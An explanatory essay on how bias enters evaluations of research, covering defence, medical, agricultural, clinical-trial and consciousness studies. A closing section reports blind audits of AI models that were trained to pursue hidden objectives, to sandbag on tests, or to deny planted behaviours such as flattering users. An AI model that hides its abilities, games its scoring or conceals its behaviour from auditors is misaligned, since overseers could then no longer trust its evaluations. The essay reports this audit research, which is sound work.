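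Even a longer window might have missed much of the science. In *Management Factors Affecting Research and Exploratory Development*, an earlier study for the Department of Defense, Bastress, Bovarnick and colleagues (1965) traced 87 events behind six weapons and classed only 11 as research. They explained that basic knowledge had often passed into textbooks, so an inventor "usually had absolutely no idea what specific bits of knowledge he tapped". They thought only two of the several hundred ideas they examined were major breakthroughs, the transistor and a high-temperature shock tube, and both came from research. Counting every event equally hides that contribution. Hindsight's percentages have the same problem, because they count the transistor as one event among hundreds.

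The choice of successes also affected the results. Weapons designers naturally respond to military needs. The electron microscope and matrix isolation are scientific tools, so it is not surprising that their histories contain a lot of science. Because both studies started from successes, neither could show how much research of either kind had led nowhere.

Interested parties also influenced the wording of Hindsight's results. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, the journalist Daniel Greenberg reported that a draft had called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small". After the National Science Foundation and the White House's science office expressed concern, the final version said that research had contributed most "when the effort was oriented".

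Hindsight checked whether its results were repeatable. Two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately, and one examined almost 40% more events than the other. The larger set included about 90% of the smaller one, and the two sets had much the same mix of funders, costs and types of organisation. This is good evidence that the teams weren't choosing events arbitrarily. But both teams traced events back only to 1945, so their agreement can't show whether that was a sensible cutoff.

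### Ten advances in heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, thought policymakers were wrong to apply lessons from weapons to medicine. They carried out their own study, which appeared in *Science* in 1976. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, set out its method as far as they could reconstruct it:

1. Forty physicians listed important advances in heart and lung medicine, and another 40 to 50 specialists voted on them. The top ten included heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio.
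2. With the help of 144 consultants, Comroe and Dripps listed 137 bodies of knowledge that the advances had required. Open-heart surgery, for example, required blood typing, anticoagulants and a machine to pump and oxygenate the blood.
3. They examined about 4,000 articles, singled out 2,500, and chose 529 as "key". A key article had an important effect on later research that led to an advance, reported something essential to one, or described its final step.
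4. They classified each key article by its aim and the type of research.

They found that 217 of the 529 articles (41%) had no clinical aim. This count was cautious, because they classed an article as clinical if it even briefly mentioned an interest in treating or explaining a disease, unless the mention came in speculation at the end.

Their other main figure, that 62% of the work was basic research, relied on a much looser definition. They counted a study as basic if the researchers were looking for the mechanism behind what they observed, so a doctor investigating how a disease developed in her patients could qualify. Two-fifths of the "basic" work had a clinical aim. Someone lobbying for laboratory science could honestly quote the 62%, but many listeners would misunderstand it.

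The share of key articles without a clinical aim also varied widely by advance, from 16% for polio prevention to 56% for new diagnostic methods, so a different top ten could have produced a very different average.

Richard Smith, then an assistant editor of the *British Medical Journal*, called the study unscientific in 1987. Comroe and Dripps hadn't explained in their paper how they chose the physicians, how many replied, or how they counted the votes. They did ask independent reviewers to pick key articles for 42 of the 137 bodies of knowledge. The reviewers picked an average of 8.4 for each, compared with Comroe and Dripps's 6.7, but the two men didn't report how many articles were on both lists. They also admitted that many articles didn't fit neatly into one category, and that an analyst's expectations would influence the results.

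Despite these weaknesses, supporters of basic research often cited the study's arguments while government spending on such research was rising, according to Grant and colleagues. People were still using it in 2010, when Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* defended it against a critic.

### An attempt to repeat the study

Grant and colleagues set out to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study, this time for the intensive care of newborn babies. They worked for the Wellcome Trust, a charity that was putting a growing share of its money into basic research. But most of the study's funding came from the research arm of Britain's National Health Service in London, which had more reason to favour applied work. They first asked 1,758 health workers to vote on the most important advances, and 45% replied.

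Grant and colleagues struggled to identify the essential knowledge behind each advance. If they interpreted "essential" strictly, every history looked the same, with a basic discovery followed by animal trials, human trials and clinical use. If they interpreted it loosely, they had no obvious place to stop. For example, doctors had known for years that giving steroids to women about to deliver early could help the babies' lungs, but widespread use came only after a statistical analysis combined the earlier trials, so the statistical method was arguably essential too. They also found no way of selecting key papers that an independent team could reproduce.

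They therefore replaced expert judgement with citations. For each of five advances, they searched for papers published between 1995 and 1999, collected everything those papers cited, and kept the most cited 5%. They repeated this until they had four generations of papers. They counted a paper as basic if a standard classification listed its journal as basic. They reported that 2% to 21% of the research was basic after four generations, which covered about 17 years.

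Their own data give a higher upper figure of 23%, for steroids before birth. More importantly, over a third of the papers were in journals that the classification didn't cover, and Grant and colleagues left these in the total. The last column below recalculates the share without them:

| Advance | Basic share, newest papers | Basic share, oldest papers | Oldest papers in classified journals only |
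|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| Replacement surfactant (helps keep the lungs open) | 8% | 21% | 39% |
| Steroids before birth | 11% | 23% | 37% |
| Intravenous feeding | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| Ultrasound | 3% | 2% | 3% |

The last column isn't necessarily more accurate, because the unclassified journals may have been less basic than the others. But a routine decision about missing data nearly doubles the highest figure. For the first three advances, the basic share was also about twice as high among the oldest papers as among the newest. Going back a few more generations of papers might have raised the share further, since half of the oldest papers were published after about 1980.

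The definitions also differed. The classification puts *Immunology* among journals of "clinical investigation", although Comroe and Dripps would have counted many papers on how the immune system works as basic. Grant and colleagues therefore showed that nobody could repeat the original study from its published description, which is a serious fault, but they didn't show that its answer was wrong. In their report, they warn readers not to over-interpret the new figures. The abstract of the journal version, *Basic research and health* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003), contrasts these figures with Comroe and Dripps's finding but omits the warning.

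A second team that follows the same written rules can check whether the first team chose its papers arbitrarily, but not whether the rules favour one side. To test the rules, researchers need to vary the time limit, the starting point or the definitions and report how much the result changes. Grant and colleagues proposed the more radical change of starting with basic research from decades earlier and tracing it forwards, which would include research that led nowhere.

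Their report also gives a good example of what counting papers can miss, because a citation count would treat an important sheep experiment as one paper among hundreds. In 1969 Liggins reported that when he used steroids to trigger early labour in sheep, the premature lambs had well-aerated lungs, while many untreated lambs died of respiratory distress. This eventually led to steroid treatment for pregnant women. The US National Institutes of Health estimated that $7.4 million of research evaluating the treatment could save between $16.5 million and $145.1 million a year.

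### A yearly return on medical research

British economists later tried to value the health gains themselves. They included Martin Buxton, whose research group had published *From Bedside to Bench*, and Jonathan Grant. Their 2008 report, *Medical Research: What's it worth?*, was written for the Medical Research Council, the Wellcome Trust and the Academy of Medical Sciences. The first two pay for much of Britain's medical research, so they had an interest in a high figure.

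For cardiovascular disease, the economists added up public and charitable spending on British research from 1975 to 1992. They estimated how much healthy life later treatments had provided, valued each year of it at £25,000, and subtracted the cost of the treatments. They credited British research with 17% of this net benefit and assumed that the benefits arrived 17 years after the spending. This gave a return of about 9% a year. The method improves on tracing successes backwards because it also counts spending on projects that failed.

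A simplified example shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose £100 of research produces health gains worth £450, all of them arriving after 17 years. The yearly return r is the interest rate at which £100 would grow to £450 in that time:

r = (450/100)^(1/17) − 1 = 9.3%

The return would be 16% if the gains arrived after 10 years and 6% if they took 25. If British research deserved twice as much of the credit, making the gains worth £900, the return after 17 years would be 14%. The economists based the 17% share on how many of the papers cited in British clinical guidelines were British, and used the age of cited papers to help estimate the delay. Both assumptions therefore have the weaknesses of citation counts, though the report gave results for a range of values.

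The report then added 30 percentage points for economic spillovers, such as the extra research that companies do when they can build on public research. That brought the total to 39%, which the funders could describe as 39p a year, for ever, for every pound spent. But more than three-quarters of the total came from the spillover figure, which the economists had taken from earlier, mostly American, studies.

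The same report put the total for mental health research at 37%, and a 2014 study put the total for cancer research at 40%. The similarity of the three results is weaker confirmation than it appears, because all of them include the same 30 percentage points. The estimates for health alone were 9%, 7% and 10%.

In 2016 Jon Sussex and colleagues used British data to estimate that spillovers from medical research were worth 15% to 18% a year. A 2018 study of research on muscle, bone and joint disease used the 18% figure. It estimated a health return of 7%, the same as for mental health research, but a total return of only 25%. With 18% for spillovers, the 39% total return estimated for cardiovascular research would fall to about 27%.

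## Returns to agricultural research, estimated by economists

The economists who valued British medical research worked for its funders, but there are too few such studies to tell whether this raised their figures. Economists have studied agricultural research far more often. *Research returns redux* (Alston, Marra and colleagues, 2000) collected 292 studies containing 1,886 estimates of the yearly return on this research. It also recorded whether each estimate was independent or a self-evaluation, made by the organisation that did the research. Once Alston and colleagues had allowed for other differences between the studies, the self-evaluations were 22 percentage points lower than the independent estimates, although self-interest would be expected to make them higher.

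### What a rate of return measures

Most of these studies begin with the cost of growing food. Suppose a new variety of wheat cuts growers' costs by 5% in a country whose crop is worth $200 million a year. The country saves about $10 million a year, which farmers share with consumers because the price of wheat falls. A common shortcut for this calculation is

yearly benefit = k × P × Q

where k is the proportional cut in costs, P is the price and Q is the quantity grown. The hard part is estimating k. Some economists work it out from yields on experimental plots or real farms. Others use statistics to relate an industry's productivity to what governments spent on research in earlier years. Either way, they have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the research. Yields might have fallen, since a lot of agricultural research only stops pests and diseases from undoing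 earlier gains.

The internal rate of return, the usual summary of these benefits and costs, is the interest rate r at which they balance:

Σ (Bⱼ − Cⱼ)/(1 + r)ʲ = 0

Here Bⱼ and Cⱼ are the benefits and costs j years after the research begins. If the wheat research costs $20 million at the start and saves $10 million a year from year 11 to year 30, r is about 13%. That is a good return for a government that can borrow at 3% to 5%.

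### Self-evaluators reported lower returns

Alston and colleagues explain their classification of the studies in a longer report, Alston, Chan-Kang and colleagues (2000), *A Meta-Analysis of Rates of Return to Agricultural R&D*. They counted 80 studies as self-evaluations and 156 as independent, and couldn't classify the other 56. An economist at one of America's state agricultural experiment stations counted as a self-evaluator if she studied only that station, but as independent if she studied the whole system of stations. Under this rule, one of Alston's earlier studies was a self-evaluation and another was independent.

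They then ran a regression on the 1,128 estimates with enough information. It estimated how much the return differed with each recorded feature of a study, such as the evaluator's employer, the kind of research or the method, holding the others constant. Self-evaluations had returns 22 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 38 points. The simple averages differ in the same direction, at 55% for self-evaluations and 67% for all other estimates. The overall average return was 65% a year, pulled up by a few enormous figures, and the median was 42%.

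Self-evaluators report lower returns than other evaluators do. This is the reverse of the pattern in psychotherapy, where researchers with an allegiance to a therapy report better results for it. Alston and colleagues offer two explanations. Self-evaluators may know more about the research and have better data, and so make fewer of the mistakes that inflate returns. Or they may lower their estimates so that people will believe them.

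The second explanation has a precedent in what may be the first attempt to value American agricultural research. In the early twentieth century James Wilson, the Secretary of Agriculture, asked his bureau chiefs what the country had gained from his department's research, and they reported that every dollar spent was producing nearly a thousand dollars of new wealth a year. According to a 1929 account that Alston and colleagues quote, Wilson said nobody would believe such figures and told them to "cut it down to $500."

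There is also some evidence that evaluators of all kinds adjust figures that look absurd. Some studies reported only a benefit-cost ratio, which is total discounted benefits divided by total discounted costs. When Alston and colleagues converted 65 of these ratios into rates of return, the converted rates were 163 percentage points higher than those other studies reported directly. They suggest that an absurd ratio is harder to spot than an absurd rate, so evaluators may have tried less hard to bring it down. But their conversion assumed that the benefits would last forever, which could also explain the gap.

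The data can't separate the two explanations, because the regression estimates only one overall effect of self-evaluation. Both explanations also fit the smaller variation in self-evaluators' estimates, which had a standard deviation of 73 points, compared with 89 for the others. Better information should reduce errors in both directions, and a wish to seem believable should remove the extremes. Telling the explanations apart would require knowing the true return on some of the research. If self-evaluators were better informed, we should trust their lower figures more, but if they were copying Wilson, the figures mostly reflect what they thought Congress would believe.

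Most of the research was government research, so working for the government is a rough sign of having a stake in the answer. Other things equal, government-employed evaluators reported returns 15 points higher than university-employed ones. The model therefore predicts that a government economist who evaluates her own agency will report a return only 7 points lower than an independent university economist would.

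### Picking winners

What the evaluators chose to study made a bigger difference than whether they were judging their own organisation's work:

| Feature of the estimate | Compared with | Difference in yearly return (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | Independent evaluation | −22 |
| Whole research programme | Single project | −41 |
| Whole institution | Single project | −69 |
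| Several institutions | Single project | −53 |
| Past research | Forecast for future research | +18 |
| Refereed journal | Other publications | −16 |

Alston and colleagues think the lower returns for larger units probably reflect selection, because people who evaluate a single project tend to pick an impressive one. In the wheat example, suppose the $20 million paid for ten breeding projects at $2 million each, and only one produced the new variety. The programme as a whole still returns 13%, but an economist who evaluates only the successful project compares the same savings with a cost of $2 million and gets 32%. Her figure is correct for that project, but it would be a mistake to quote it as the return on wheat research.

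An oil company expects to drill some dry holes, and judges its exploration by the total profit from all its wells. Failure may be even more common in agricultural research, where Alston and colleagues say that perhaps as few as one project in 20 leads to something farmers can use. Evaluating a whole institution avoids the bias of studying only successful projects, because it includes the cost of the failures. It should also include overheads and basic research, which a study of one project can easily leave out, so those costs may explain part of the difference between project and institution estimates.

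Choosing successful projects to study could also explain why studies of past research reported higher returns than forecasts, since only someone looking back knows which projects succeeded. Alston and colleagues add that people more often study past research to justify it, and make forecasts to decide where to spend money. But this result is less secure than the one for single projects, because it only just reached statistical significance and the simple average return was higher for forecasts (86%) than for past research (59%).

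The regression holds the size of the unit constant, so it would not detect one way insiders might favour themselves. If they evaluated single successes more often than independent economists did, the regression would attribute the higher returns to the choice of a single project rather than to self-evaluation. Any such habit wasn't strong enough to put self-evaluators ahead overall, since their simple average was also lower. It is still worth checking who chose the project before considering who calculated the return.

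### Six trillion dollars

Before these studies, the conventional wisdom was that agricultural research returned 40% to 60% a year. Only 21% of the estimates that Alston and colleagues collected fell in that range. The highest was over 700,000% a year. At that rate, one dollar would grow to $2,401 trillion in four years, more than 80 times world output in 1997.

Even 50% is hard to believe if it works like interest. The United States spent $1.21 billion on public agricultural research in 1980. After 21 years at 50%, that would have become

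$1.21 billion × 1.5²¹ ≈ $6 trillion

In a report, Alston and colleagues calculated that money invested in agricultural research would have grown to $4 trillion after 20 years at a rate of return far above 8%. Their shorter article describes the result as 70 years' worth of American agriculture's contribution to GDP. At 8%, the same money would have grown to about $6 billion, which they considered more plausible and still a good return.

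The check shows that nobody should read these returns as interest rates, but it doesn't show that the estimates of benefits were wrong. An internal rate of return behaves like interest only if people can reinvest the gains at the same rate. In the wheat example, $20 million growing at 13% for 30 years would become about $830 million, but the savings add up to only $200 million. The rest would have to come from farmers and shoppers investing their savings at 13% as soon as they received them. Zvi Griliches, whose study of hybrid corn started much of this literature, made the same objection in 1958, complaining that at 40% a year the method valued a dollar spent in 1910 at $2,300 in 1933.

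The modified internal rate of return avoids this by assuming that the gains earn an ordinary interest rate i. In its simplest form it is

(1 + i) × (benefit-cost ratio)^(1/T) − 1

where T is the number of years. Hurley, Rao and Pardey (2014), in *Re-examining the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural Research*, examined 2,242 estimates from 372 studies and recalculated the returns in this way. The median fell from 39% to 9.8% a year. They still thought that was high enough to question why many countries were scaling back public spending on agricultural research.

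The database has since grown to 2,829 evaluations from 492 studies published between 1958 and 2015, according to a draft of *Recalibrating the Reported Returns to Agricultural R&D* (Rao, Hurley and Pardey, 2017). In the version published in 2020, Rao and colleagues put the median reported return at 37.5% and the median modified return at 16.4%, assuming an interest rate of 10% and a period of 30 years. The median benefit-cost ratio was 5.4. The 2014 median was probably lower because it was calculated with lower interest rates, since a profitable project's modified return normally exceeds the assumed rate. In the 2017 draft, the average modified return rose from about 14% at an interest rate of 5% to about 25% at a rate of 20%. The modified return is a more sensible measure than the old one, but it depends on an assumed interest rate, which the old one didn't need.

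Not all economists have accepted the change. James Oehmke, who still defends the older measure, published a comment on the 2014 article, and Hurley and colleagues replied. The older measure can show whether a project earns more than the money costs, which may be all a government needs to know about a single project. It is much less useful for choosing between projects. Rao and colleagues ranked 412 estimates by each measure for their draft, and many moved more than 100 places between the two rankings.

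Large gaps between groups of studies can also almost vanish when modified returns are used. In the draft, the average reported return was 67% in the United States and 45% in sub-Saharan Africa, but the average modified returns were 17.5% and 17.0%. Self-evaluations and independent evaluations also differed by about 22 points in reported returns, so the difference in their modified returns might be similarly small.

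Using the modified return doesn't correct the bias from choosing successful projects to evaluate. With an interest rate of 10%, the modified return is about 12% for the whole wheat programme and 21% for the successful project alone. If most of the studies in the database evaluated research already known to have succeeded, 16.4% is still too high an estimate of the return to research in general.

### How independent were the independent evaluators?

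The regression explained only about a third of the variation in returns (R² = 0.35). Much of the rest presumably came from details that Alston and colleagues didn't record, some of which may differ between self-evaluations and other studies. For example, an institute might be more likely to evaluate itself when its research is slow to produce returns. Its lower figures would then be correct, but they wouldn't be evidence of how insiders judge.

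The 22-point difference is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The studies contained an average of 6.5 estimates, and estimates from the same study often share data and assumptions. Alston and colleagues recognised this but treated the estimates as independent, hoping that a large dataset would make the problem small. It doesn't if the estimates are clustered. On a rough calculation, a correlation of just 0.15 between estimates from the same study would make the difference statistically insignificant. The evidence against a large upward bias in self-evaluations is therefore stronger than the evidence that self-evaluations really produce lower estimates.

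The comparison group is a more serious problem. Of the 292 studies, 83 had a first author at one of America's land-grant universities, which do much of the country's agricultural research, and 68 had a first author employed by a government. Another 27 came from international research centres. An economist at a land-grant university who evaluated somebody else's wheat programme counted as independent, although she belonged to the same research system and might have depended on the same budgets. The regression mostly compares people who judged their own organisation with people who judged their colleagues' organisations. If both groups overrated agricultural research equally, the regression would show no difference.

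Even the self-evaluators differed somewhat from therapists who test their own therapies. Most people who estimate these returns are economists, and those who work at research institutes may never have bred a plant. They have an interest in their employer's reputation, but not the attachment of someone who spent ten years developing a variety. That may be one reason their estimates weren't higher than other people's. They were also valuing other scientists' work, unlike the economists who counted citations to their own discipline.

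Evaluators may also be more likely to study a field when it needs defending. Alston and colleagues say that demand for such studies is highest when funding is most at risk. They found six studies from 1958 to 1969 and 164 from 1990 to 1998. Meanwhile, growth in public spending on agricultural research in rich countries had slowed from 2.7% a year in the 1970s to 1.7% in the 1980s. If high reported returns were meant to persuade governments to spend more, they had little success, and Hurley and colleagues suspect that policymakers found them implausible.

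Alston and colleagues were insiders too. One of them worked at the International Food Policy Research Institute, which published the longer report and says in its foreword that it has long argued for spending on agricultural research. Their finding about self-evaluations suited the field, but most of their other findings didn't. They concluded that the commonly quoted averages revealed "little meaningful information", and they drew attention to the selection of successful research for evaluation.

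The Supporters of Agricultural Research Foundation, an advocacy group, commissioned an estimate of what the world had gained from CGIAR, the largest international network of agricultural research centres. *The Magic of CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) put the gain at $10 for every $1 invested. Pardey and Rao had earlier helped to cut the median return for agricultural research from 39% to 9.8%, so it would be unfair to dismiss their figure because of who paid for it. But the estimate draws on more than 400 earlier studies, according to *Rekindling the Slow Magic of Agricultural R&D* in Issues in Science and Technology. If the people who wrote those studies mostly chose successful research to evaluate, the $10 figure is too high, however carefully Alston, Pardey and Rao worked.

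## Tests whose result supporters cannot steer

An economist who knows which wheat varieties succeeded can choose one of them to evaluate. Insiders lose that freedom if they must commit to their choices before anyone knows the results, or if someone else hides the right answer from them. Researchers in medicine, neuroscience and AI safety have tried versions of these methods. Insiders still did much of the work because they had the skills, but they had less control over what counted as success.

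### Heart trials before and after registration

Clinical trials usually measure many outcomes. A heart drug that doesn't prevent deaths may still lower blood pressure, and a researcher who chooses the primary outcome after seeing the results can report the lower blood pressure as a success. Preregistration removes that choice by making researchers name the primary outcome in a public register before the trial starts.

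*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. The paper's trial-by-trial tables match these totals, and chance would very rarely produce such a large difference (p = 0.0005). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

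Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to make that measure the main outcome, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. Choosing the main outcome late could therefore account for the earlier successes, but this doesn't prove that researchers did so.

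Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Placebos were the comparison in 64% of the later trials and 60% of the earlier ones, so a shift towards testing new drugs against effective treatments probably doesn't explain the change. Drug companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favourable results more likely. Two other changes are harder to dismiss: ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and NHLBI had become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

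A change in primary outcomes explains little of the drop in the share of trials with a benefit. On a rough classification of the trials in the tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials but only 4 of the 25 later ones had a primary outcome such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which is easier to change than the number of heart attacks. Among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the share with a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

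Registration may explain less of the fall than the headline figures suggest. Twelve of the 25 later trials were first funded before a 1997 law created the register, so they can't have registered before they began, though registration could still have stopped their authors from switching outcomes at the end. Still, 8% is low even for very large trials. Of the 120 in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 (28%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin say that they can't show registration caused the fall. Nobody could show it from these data, because the registered trials all fall on one side of 2000 and the unregistered ones all fall on the other.

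Preregistration also relies on people agreeing what success would be. Nobody has to argue that fewer heart attacks would be good.

### Rival theories of consciousness

A researcher can preregister an experiment and still choose one that suits her theory. This may have happened often in research on consciousness, where two leading theories differ on which parts of the brain matter. According to global neuronal workspace theory, developed chiefly by Stanislas Dehaene, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a central role. In integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself and is located mainly towards the back of the brain.

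Itay Yaron, Liad Mudrik and two colleagues built ConTraSt (2022), a database of 412 experiments that researchers had interpreted in light of at least one of four theories. A classifier given only an experiment's methods correctly predicted which theory it would support 80% of the time. Guessing from how often each theory was supported would have been right 68% of the time. Only 15% of the experiments challenged any theory.

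Cleeremans argues in *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, a commentary on the database, that the link between methods and conclusions needn't mean bias, because the theories often concern different aspects of consciousness. The data partly support him. Experiments that favoured integrated information theory mostly compared states such as waking and sleep, while those that favoured workspace theory mostly studied what people were conscious of when awake. When Yaron and colleagues analysed these two kinds of experiment separately, methods predicted conclusions much less accurately. But researchers who test a theory only with its usual kind of experiment will still miss many results that could count against it.

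Mudrik and her two senior co-authors on the database, Lucia Melloni and Michael Pitts, also led the Cogitate Consortium, which tried a remedy called adversarial collaboration. Supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report the consortium's first experiment. It showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. Researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners or, in patients with epilepsy, with electrodes inside the skull. The main results were:

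| Test | Workspace theory (front of the brain) | Integrated information theory (back of the brain) |
|---|---|---|
| Does activity there reveal what the person saw? | The kind of picture, but mostly not which way it faced | Both |
| Does activity follow the predicted timing? | A burst when the picture appeared, but not the predicted second burst when it vanished | Activity lasted as long as the picture at some electrodes |
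| Do the predicted areas work in step? | Only in an exploratory analysis | Briefly, but not for as long as the picture lasted |

Each theory therefore failed a test that its own supporters had approved, a notable result in a field where few experiments challenge any theory. Workspace theory's timing prediction failed especially clearly. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts, although many responded strongly when the picture appeared. Integrated information theory passed its timing test because 25 of 657 electrodes showed lasting activity. The agreed rules were lenient, since evidence from one feature of the pictures could be enough to avoid a failure.

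Neither side gave up its theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), Melanie Boly, who supports integrated information theory, told the audience at the announcement that the results corroborated its overall claim. She thought limited sampling might explain the missing synchrony. Dehaene was pleased that pictures irrelevant to the participants' task had still produced a signal at the front of the brain. He suggested that the second burst was missing because people's minds had wandered. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who coined the term "adversarial collaboration", had warned the organisers about this, saying that rivals' "IQ leaps 15 points" when they meet an inconvenient result.

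Boly's excuse has some merit, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas relevant to her theory, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Dehaene also complained that the experiment hadn't tested the mathematical core of integrated information theory. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of either theory could keep its core and change their minds about where in the brain it applies.

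Some outsiders thought the experiment was misguided. The New York Times (2025) reports that 124 experts signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and said the experiment hadn't tested its fundamental claims. Hakwan Lau, who helped write the letter, has his own theory of consciousness. Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, welcomed the study and said the best one could hope for was that "other people may change their minds". That would be enough for a funder, which needs a fair result more than it needs the losing side to concede.

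Supporters also kept more influence than the design suggests. Ferrante and colleagues say they separated the theories' proponents from data collection and analysis. But the list of contributions on the consortium's own page, ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, names Boly as head of one of the sites that recorded from electrodes and as an adviser on methods. The choice of experiment may have mattered too. Tononi was particularly keen on this one, while Dehaene preferred another, in which people play a distracting video game and sometimes fail to notice a picture. Integrated information theory came out slightly ahead on the scorecard shown at the announcement, but after ConTraSt, it would be unwise to read much into that lead before seeing the results of the experiment Dehaene preferred.

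*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

### Looking for a flaw that someone else planted

The consortium could only check predictions, because nobody knows the true theory of consciousness. In a blind audit of an AI model, one team trains a flaw into the model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is, so the second team's findings can be checked against a known answer.

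Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise in 2025 with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. The result was encouraging, but the exercise included no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often the same auditors would have wrongly reported a hidden objective in one.

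In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic added decoys. Their auditors had to find which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. Two were, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. After a combined 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

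Once the auditors knew the answers, they and the team that had trained the models tried more techniques, including sparse autoencoders, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this is weak evidence that those techniques would have worked in the blind audit. Without the blind stage, they could have published only the later successes, and readers would have had a much more favorable view of the results. However, five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often audits fail. The models' trainers also tried hard to fool the auditors, which would not happen with a flaw that arose by accident.

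Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead, so they could compare many tools on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and had been trained not to admit it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

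With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best extra tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, and raised the figure to between 51.6% and 58.0% without looking inside the model being tested. Interpretability tools helped on some of the easier models, but on average did worse than chat alone on models given the more effective training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. On the hardest type, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

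One case in the benchmark would make sparse autoencoders look good if it were reported alone. The agent found a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so success on it is less impressive than success on an unfamiliar model.

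Six of the researchers had helped to create Petri, an automated auditing tool, so they had reason to hope it would do well, but it scored 30.9%, worse than plain chat. The researchers still made many choices that could have affected the ranking, such as how to filter each tool's output. The poor results for interpretability may also be partly due to the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. In one case a sparse autoencoder found features closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent failed to draw the right conclusion from them. A stronger agent or a human expert might have drawn it.

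A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training, because the narrow training used to plant it changes only a small part of what the model represents. Blind audits are good evidence about who can find planted flaws, but they can't include kinds of flaws that their designers haven't thought of.

### Which AI safety agendas could use them?

Interpretability is the best candidate for such a test. In a blind audit, an outsider can set researchers a task with a known answer, whereas DeepMind's team proposed its own proxy tasks. A fair contest would borrow from all three arrangements. A neutral group would prepare the models, including harmless ones, and register the scoring rules. Interpretability researchers would then compete against people who only talk to the models, with equal time and computing power. Each side would tune its own method, so nobody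 would have to trust enthusiasts to tune a rival method fairly. The contest would measure how well interpretability finds hidden flaws, but not how much it adds to scientific understanding, which some of its defenders value more.

RLHF is harder to test because the dispute about it concerns several claims. It is easy enough to preregister a test of whether a new version of the training reduces bad behaviour. A company could publish the improvement it expects, and an outside group such as METR could write the tests and keep them secret until training ends.

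A blind audit could test whether RLHF only hides bad behaviour. One team would plant a flaw in several copies of a model, another would give half of them ordinary RLHF, and auditors who didn't know which half would look for the flaw in all of them. Sheshadri and colleagues have already shown that training can make a model much less likely to admit a behaviour it still has. But they trained the models to keep the behaviour, so ordinary RLHF may work differently.

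These tests would not settle whether Christiano's early work on RLHF did more good than harm, since nobody can observe a world without it. But people who disagree about a new training method could register forecasts before its release, such as how much safety research will use it within two years and how soon rival companies will adopt it. The results would test some of the assumptions behind each side's estimate of the method's value, though not the estimate itself.

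Agent foundations is hard to test because the dispute is mainly about whether its theorems will ever help anyone build safer AI. The 2016 review of MIRI came close to a preregistered test, since Soares gave probabilities for the reviewers' verdicts beforehand. It settled little because MIRI expected the reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. An adversarial collaboration needs an outcome to which the two sides assign clearly different probabilities.

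One candidate is practical use. Suppose supporters of agent foundations thought there was a 15% chance that its theorems would help someone fix a real AI system in the next ten years, and critics thought there was a 5% chance. A funder who began undecided between them, at 50%, should move to 75% in the supporters' favour if this happened. If it didn't, the funder should move only to

0.85 / (0.85 + 0.95) = 47%

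Both sides think this second result is far more likely, so they would probably wait ten years and learn almost nothing. A longer deadline would make the test more informative, but the funder has to decide now.

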